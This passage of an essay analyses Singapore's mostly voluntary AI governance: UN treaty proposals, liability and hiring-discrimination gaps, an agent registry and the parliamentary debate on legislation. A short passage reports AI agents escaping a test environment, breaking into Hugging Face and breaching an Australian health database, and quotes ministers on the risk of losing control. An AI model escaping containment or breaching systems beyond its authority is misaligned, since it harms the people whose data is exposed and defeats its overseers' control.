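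At the United Nations, Singapore has called for more than voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, still spoke in general terms at a UN dialogue in Geneva, calling for "patient, sustained effort" on infrastructure, skills and governance, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. But *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on 26 September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly it should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty would set out basic principles and create institutions to develop them, as the UN's climate convention does.

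Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set common technical standards, citing the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. He thought it too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, but he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He cautiously asked states to consider a convention and did not present a draft.

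In the same week, Singapore joined more than twenty countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, on the most advanced AI models. Garekar reports that the declaration calls for binding international oversight by governments in place of corporate self-regulation. This is in tension with Singapore's voluntary domestic frameworks, but the two can be reconciled because Singapore's guidance is mostly for companies that use AI, while the companies that build the most advanced models are nearly all foreign. A small state is unlikely to be able to control those companies alone, so it has good reason to want an international rule. Still, a government that signs such a declaration no longer believes voluntary measures are enough for every kind of AI.

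### Can other countries copy it?

One argument for the model is that Singapore is a small trading state whose companies have to do business with the United States, the EU and China, which have different rules. A strict law of its own could add a fourth set of requirements. Voluntary guidance aligned with other countries' frameworks avoids this. Verstappen connects the policy to the open trade and investment on which Singapore has built its growth since 1965. Trajano adds that light regulation has made it easier to sign agreements abroad, such as one on AI cooperation with Australia, and notes that Singapore worked with Rwanda on an AI "playbook" for small states in 2024. This reasoning applies fairly well to other small, open economies but poorly to the EU, whose market is so large that foreign companies often adapt to its rules.

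Waiting is also less risky for Singapore because it can legislate fast. The same party has governed since 1959, usually with a very large majority, so if voluntary guidance fails, the government can quickly replace it with law. Companies know this, which gives them a reason to take the guidance seriously. In a country where a divided parliament may take years to pass a technology law, a temporary voluntary approach could easily become permanent.

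Trajano, who works at a Singaporean university, instead sees Singapore's ability to regulate AI as a reason to do so. Singapore has already shown with its Cybersecurity Act that it can write and apply technology law. Trajano argues that if even the best-prepared country in the region holds back from regulating AI, it "risks setting a negative example" for its neighbours and leaves gaps that bad actors can exploit. On this view, the voluntary approach made sense while governments were building expertise, but Singapore should now move beyond it.

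Less-prepared countries can adopt Singapore's text at almost no cost, but they would also need companies with the staff to apply it and a government able to step in when those companies don't. Trajano found that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no national AI strategy in September 2025 and were following the ASEAN guide closely. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, credits the guide with starting a regional discussion, but warns that its checks will cost small firms disproportionately and that workers with the necessary skills, such as cybersecurity, are scarce. The guide acknowledges that a central AI oversight body may be too much for a smaller company.

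## Is voluntary governance shaped with industry enough?

Singapore could pass and enforce an AI law, and its critics, including MPs and academics in Singapore, ask whether it should. Several of the MPs who pressed the government on this in 2026 belong to the governing party, so the disagreement isn't only between government and opposition.

### Penalties and redress

A company that ignores the Model Framework pays no fine, and the framework gives nobody a right to compensation. Allen and colleagues write that the absence of strict rules "raises questions about long-term accountability", particularly as generative AI brings new risks such as misinformation, and that more enforceable governance could help.

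They also report a comparison, which one of them co-wrote, of how six jurisdictions cover fifteen tasks in governing generative AI. Singapore did well on testing models and was the only one of the six to deal fully with toxic output. It had significant gaps in five tasks, including upholding users' rights and control. The count is rough, because one task appears both as a gap and as partly covered. But one would expect a gap in users' rights, because the guidance tells companies how to behave and not what the public can demand.

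The government replies that other laws already cover many of the harms. On 7 July, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) cited as examples the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the police disrupt scams that use AI, and the requirement that employers who use AI still hire fairly. Where existing law falls short, the government passes a narrow statute, as it did in 2024 to stop the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing election candidates. Such a statute can specify the harm precisely and doesn't need a legal definition of AI, which Allen and colleagues consider hard to draft.

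This reply works for conduct that is illegal whatever tool the offender uses, but it is weaker when a system causes harm without anyone being careless. The MP Cai Yinzhou asked about this case in May 2026. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the model can give a dangerous answer even after the company has taken every reasonable precaution. A negligence claim would then probably fail, because the claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care. Under strict liability, which Cai raised as an option, the company would have to pay anyway. Allen and colleagues note that Singapore has no product liability statute that a claimant could use instead.

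MDDI (2026) answered that courts can apply contract and tort law in appropriate cases and that it would study whether gaps in accountability call for new legal measures. The Generative AI Framework had already suggested in 2024 that governments update the law to make compensation easier.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company's software scores job applications and rejects a well-qualified 52-year-old before anyone reads her application. She suspects her age counted against her.

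An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would have to do a good deal to follow the voluntary frameworks. The Model Framework suggests having a person review the decision, because a wrong rejection could hurt the applicant badly. The employer should also tell applicants that it uses AI and let them respond, and it could choose to test the software for age bias with AI Verify. If the employer takes none of these steps, the applicant has no claim on that ground.

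The Personal Data Protection Act does bind the employer. It governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, and it generally lets people see the data held about them. But it makes exceptions for recruitment. An employer may use data without consent when it needs the data to judge someone's suitability for a job, and it may withhold opinions that it keeps solely for that purpose. A score produced by hiring software plausibly counts as such an opinion, in which case the applicant could get a copy of the form she filled in but not the score that led to her rejection.

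Patrick Tay, an MP and trade union leader, asked the government in May 2026 whether it would require risk assessments, human oversight and transparency for AI in employment, with penalties, instead of relying on voluntary frameworks. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) that the effects of other countries' measures were not clear and that it was studying the matter. Meanwhile, employers using AI must comply with the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act and with the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices, which the government agreed with employers and unions.

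The guidelines require employers to hire on merit. They are not a statute, but the ministry can restrict an offending company's right to hire foreign workers, which is a serious penalty in Singapore. The penalty does not compensate the applicant, though.

The Workplace Fairness Act would help her more. It will bar employers from basing hiring decisions on grounds such as age, sex, race or disability, and a companion law sends disputes to mediation and then, if necessary, to a tribunal. Parliament passed the Act in January 2025. The government planned to bring it into force by the end of 2027 and was still calling it "upcoming" in July 2026. MDDI (2025) nevertheless listed it in October 2025 among the laws that cover AI risks.

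Even with the Act in force, she would have to connect the rejection to her age. The software may never have received her date of birth and may have scored her lower for a degree from the 1990s or a long career. Only the employer and its supplier would know how it scored her. The best evidence would be the records and bias tests that the voluntary frameworks recommend, but a careless employer is unlikely to have them. A legal duty to keep such records would help her more than another general ban on discrimination. In July, the MP Alex Yeo asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, including those on employment, and MDDI made no commitment.

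### Guidance written with companies

Companies help write the guidance they are later asked to follow, which is why Simon Chesterman complains about their influence. IMDA's role adds to the worry because it must both attract technology companies and decide what to ask of them.

The usual defence of voluntary governance is that officials need to learn from companies before they set rules. Allen and colleagues cite officials who said in 2023 that they were studying how industry used AI so they could work out what regulation might be needed. Allen and colleagues also think IMDA's two roles, which separate divisions carry out, have probably helped this collaboration. In its May 2026 strategy update, the Singapore government described voluntary frameworks as a way to "first test our assumptions".

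Finance shows how voluntary governance shaped with industry can work. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in 2025. It had issued them by October 2026 and planned to ask the industry in 2027 what more it needed on AI agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Like the Model Framework, the guidelines are not law, but the Authority supervises the banks and can hold poor compliance against them when it assesses their risks, whereas a shop that ignores the Model Framework has no such supervisor.

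Learning from companies makes sense for technical questions. An official who has never seen a bank's AI agent fail will probably write a bad rule for such agents. But companies have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear for cheaper services, and they have a stake in the answer.

If the voluntary phase is a test, the government also needs to measure the results. In February 2026 Cai asked how the ministry intended to audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) began its answer by saying that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. The strategy update's chapter on trust gives the number of AI Verify Foundation members and of applications tested in its sandbox. It doesn't give the number of companies that follow the frameworks, or compare the harm done by those that do and those that don't. Hagemann had noticed the same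 lack of research in 2024. This lack weakens the government's case more than its critics', because the government describes the policy as a test.

### What companies build in the meantime

*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, an autumn 2025 response in *Issues in Science and Technology* to an essay on Singapore's AI regulation, goes further. It is by the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, the post Jason Grant Allen held when *Governing intelligence* appeared that January. The director argues that light regulation is not neutral, because it leaves companies to build the infrastructure that everyone will later depend on. The director also argues that the idea that innovation needs protection from government is historically wrong, because decades of public investment, especially by the American defence sector, produced the AI industry. Singapore may therefore need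 to reconsider how much freedom it gives technology firms.

In a November 2026 debate, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry of AI agents. A bank approached by an agent, for example, could check who owns it and what its owner allows it to do. Jasmin Lau, a junior minister, supported the aim, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), but said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess later whether a national registry was needed. IMDA is already exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. Visa and Google have their own efforts for online shopping and payments.

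Companies may settle who can register an agent, what the record contains and who can see it before the government finishes its assessment. Changing those choices later would be expensive. But agents will deal with sellers and banks in many countries, so a registry that only Singapore uses would not help them much. The government at least sees the value of a registry for its own use, since its technology agency, GovTech, is building one to track the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

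The director's own proposal is moderate, with binding rules that might come sector by sector as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. The government also prefers to work by sector, so the two disagree mainly about how soon guidance should become compulsory.

### Misuse and severe risks

In the essay that prompted this response, *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, Harjani (2025) doubted that existing law plus voluntary guidance was enough for the most serious risks. Harjani argued that discussion of AI governance concentrates on accidental harm, such as bias, and gives too little attention to people who deliberately misuse AI or trick it, for example by fooling a face recognition system that controls entry to a building. Harjani also observed that Singapore had carefully avoided the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

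The first complaint was a little harsh even at the time, because Singapore's government had published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. The complaint has since become much harder to justify. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) asked how to prevent automated cyberattacks and manage a potential loss of human control. In May 2026 MDDI announced that the Cyber Security Agency was writing to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure to tell them to review their defences against AI-enabled threats.

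The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was blunter in September. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him saying that "loss of control is a very real risk" and that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you". He also warned that AI could make it easier to develop biological or chemical weapons.

By then AI agents had already broken into real systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Chee (2026) in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June. OpenAI had found the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only weeks later.

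The MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify Singapore's authorities of such incidents. In AsiaOne's report, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026), the junior minister Tan Kiat How did not say that they must. He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, that organisations had to protect themselves, and that the government would keep reviewing its existing rules on incident reporting. On 13 October the senior minister K. Shanmugam said that Singapore and other countries had asked the big AI companies for full and immediate transparency (Chee, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, 2026). Two weeks later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*,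 2026).

So officials now take severe risks seriously, but they still depend largely on requests to get information from foreign developers. The voluntary frameworks can't solve this problem because they are written mainly for companies that deploy AI in Singapore. A law could require any developer that sells its models there to report a breach quickly. OpenAI, which helped build the government's Chat.Gov.SG chatbot, would have an obvious reason to comply. But such a law would not reach criminals who download a model and run it themselves. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, made this point on 2 October when she called developers' safeguards important but insufficient, and said Singapore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen its cyber defences.

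### The debate on legislation

The government has moved towards accepting that it may need binding rules, but it has not said which ones or when. In October 2025 the opposition MP Andre Low asked for the government's specific plan to regulate AI agents. MDDI replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", that existing guidelines and regulations applied, and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them.

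On 6 May 2026, Sylvia Lim, who chairs the opposition Workers' Party, asked what would trigger a change from the voluntary Agentic AI Framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger and said it would monitor how different sectors used agents. Two weeks later, the government promised in the strategy update to keep its rules under review, including by "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation". It said it would "not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", but that its approach should remain "practical and calibrated". This was a change from 2023, when officials said they were not planning a dedicated AI law.

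Alex Yeo quoted the second of those promises back to the ministry and asked what "necessary" meant. In its July reply, the ministry listed three considerations, which were how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. These are sensible but set no thresholds, so the employer with the hiring software could not tell from them whether or when to expect a law.

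MDDI has since used the reply as its standard answer. In August, when Cai asked about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI referred him to it. In September, when Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for chatbots that deal with healthcare, children or personal data, MDDI (2026) called IMDA's chatbot guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and listed the same three considerations.

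One reason for the caution is that officials don't yet know what to require. Teo said in July that the errors and safety problems of AI agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). That is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weak one against simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents or having a person approve irreversible actions, because these are most useful when nobody can predict the failures.

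Teo came closest to endorsing regulation on 17 September, when she compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", and that the industry would never have grown without such assurances. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports her conclusion that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI".

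Teo concedes more in her comparison with aviation than the ministry does in its parliamentary answers. Aviation safety rests on compulsory rules, and Teo said the safeguards helped the industry grow. In 2018, IMDA's Yeong Zee Kin had defended the voluntary approach by arguing that legislation might stifle innovation. But Teo added that safeguards for AI were still taking shape, and her examples of current work included AI Verify and the voluntary frameworks.

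On 6 October Teo told Parliament in a written reply that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day Tan Kiat How said that the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous systems while monitoring developments abroad. This was almost word for word what MDDI had told Andre Low a year earlier. In the meantime the review had produced the Agentic AI Framework, which is also voluntary.

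Singapore still had no general AI law by early November, when Lau set out the government's plans for agents without announcing a bill. The strategy update's chapter on computing names one forthcoming statute, the Digital Infrastructure Act, which is meant to raise sustainability standards for data centres. Binding rules are more likely to come first in particular sectors. Tan Kiat How said that regulators already work with the operators of critical infrastructure to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not".
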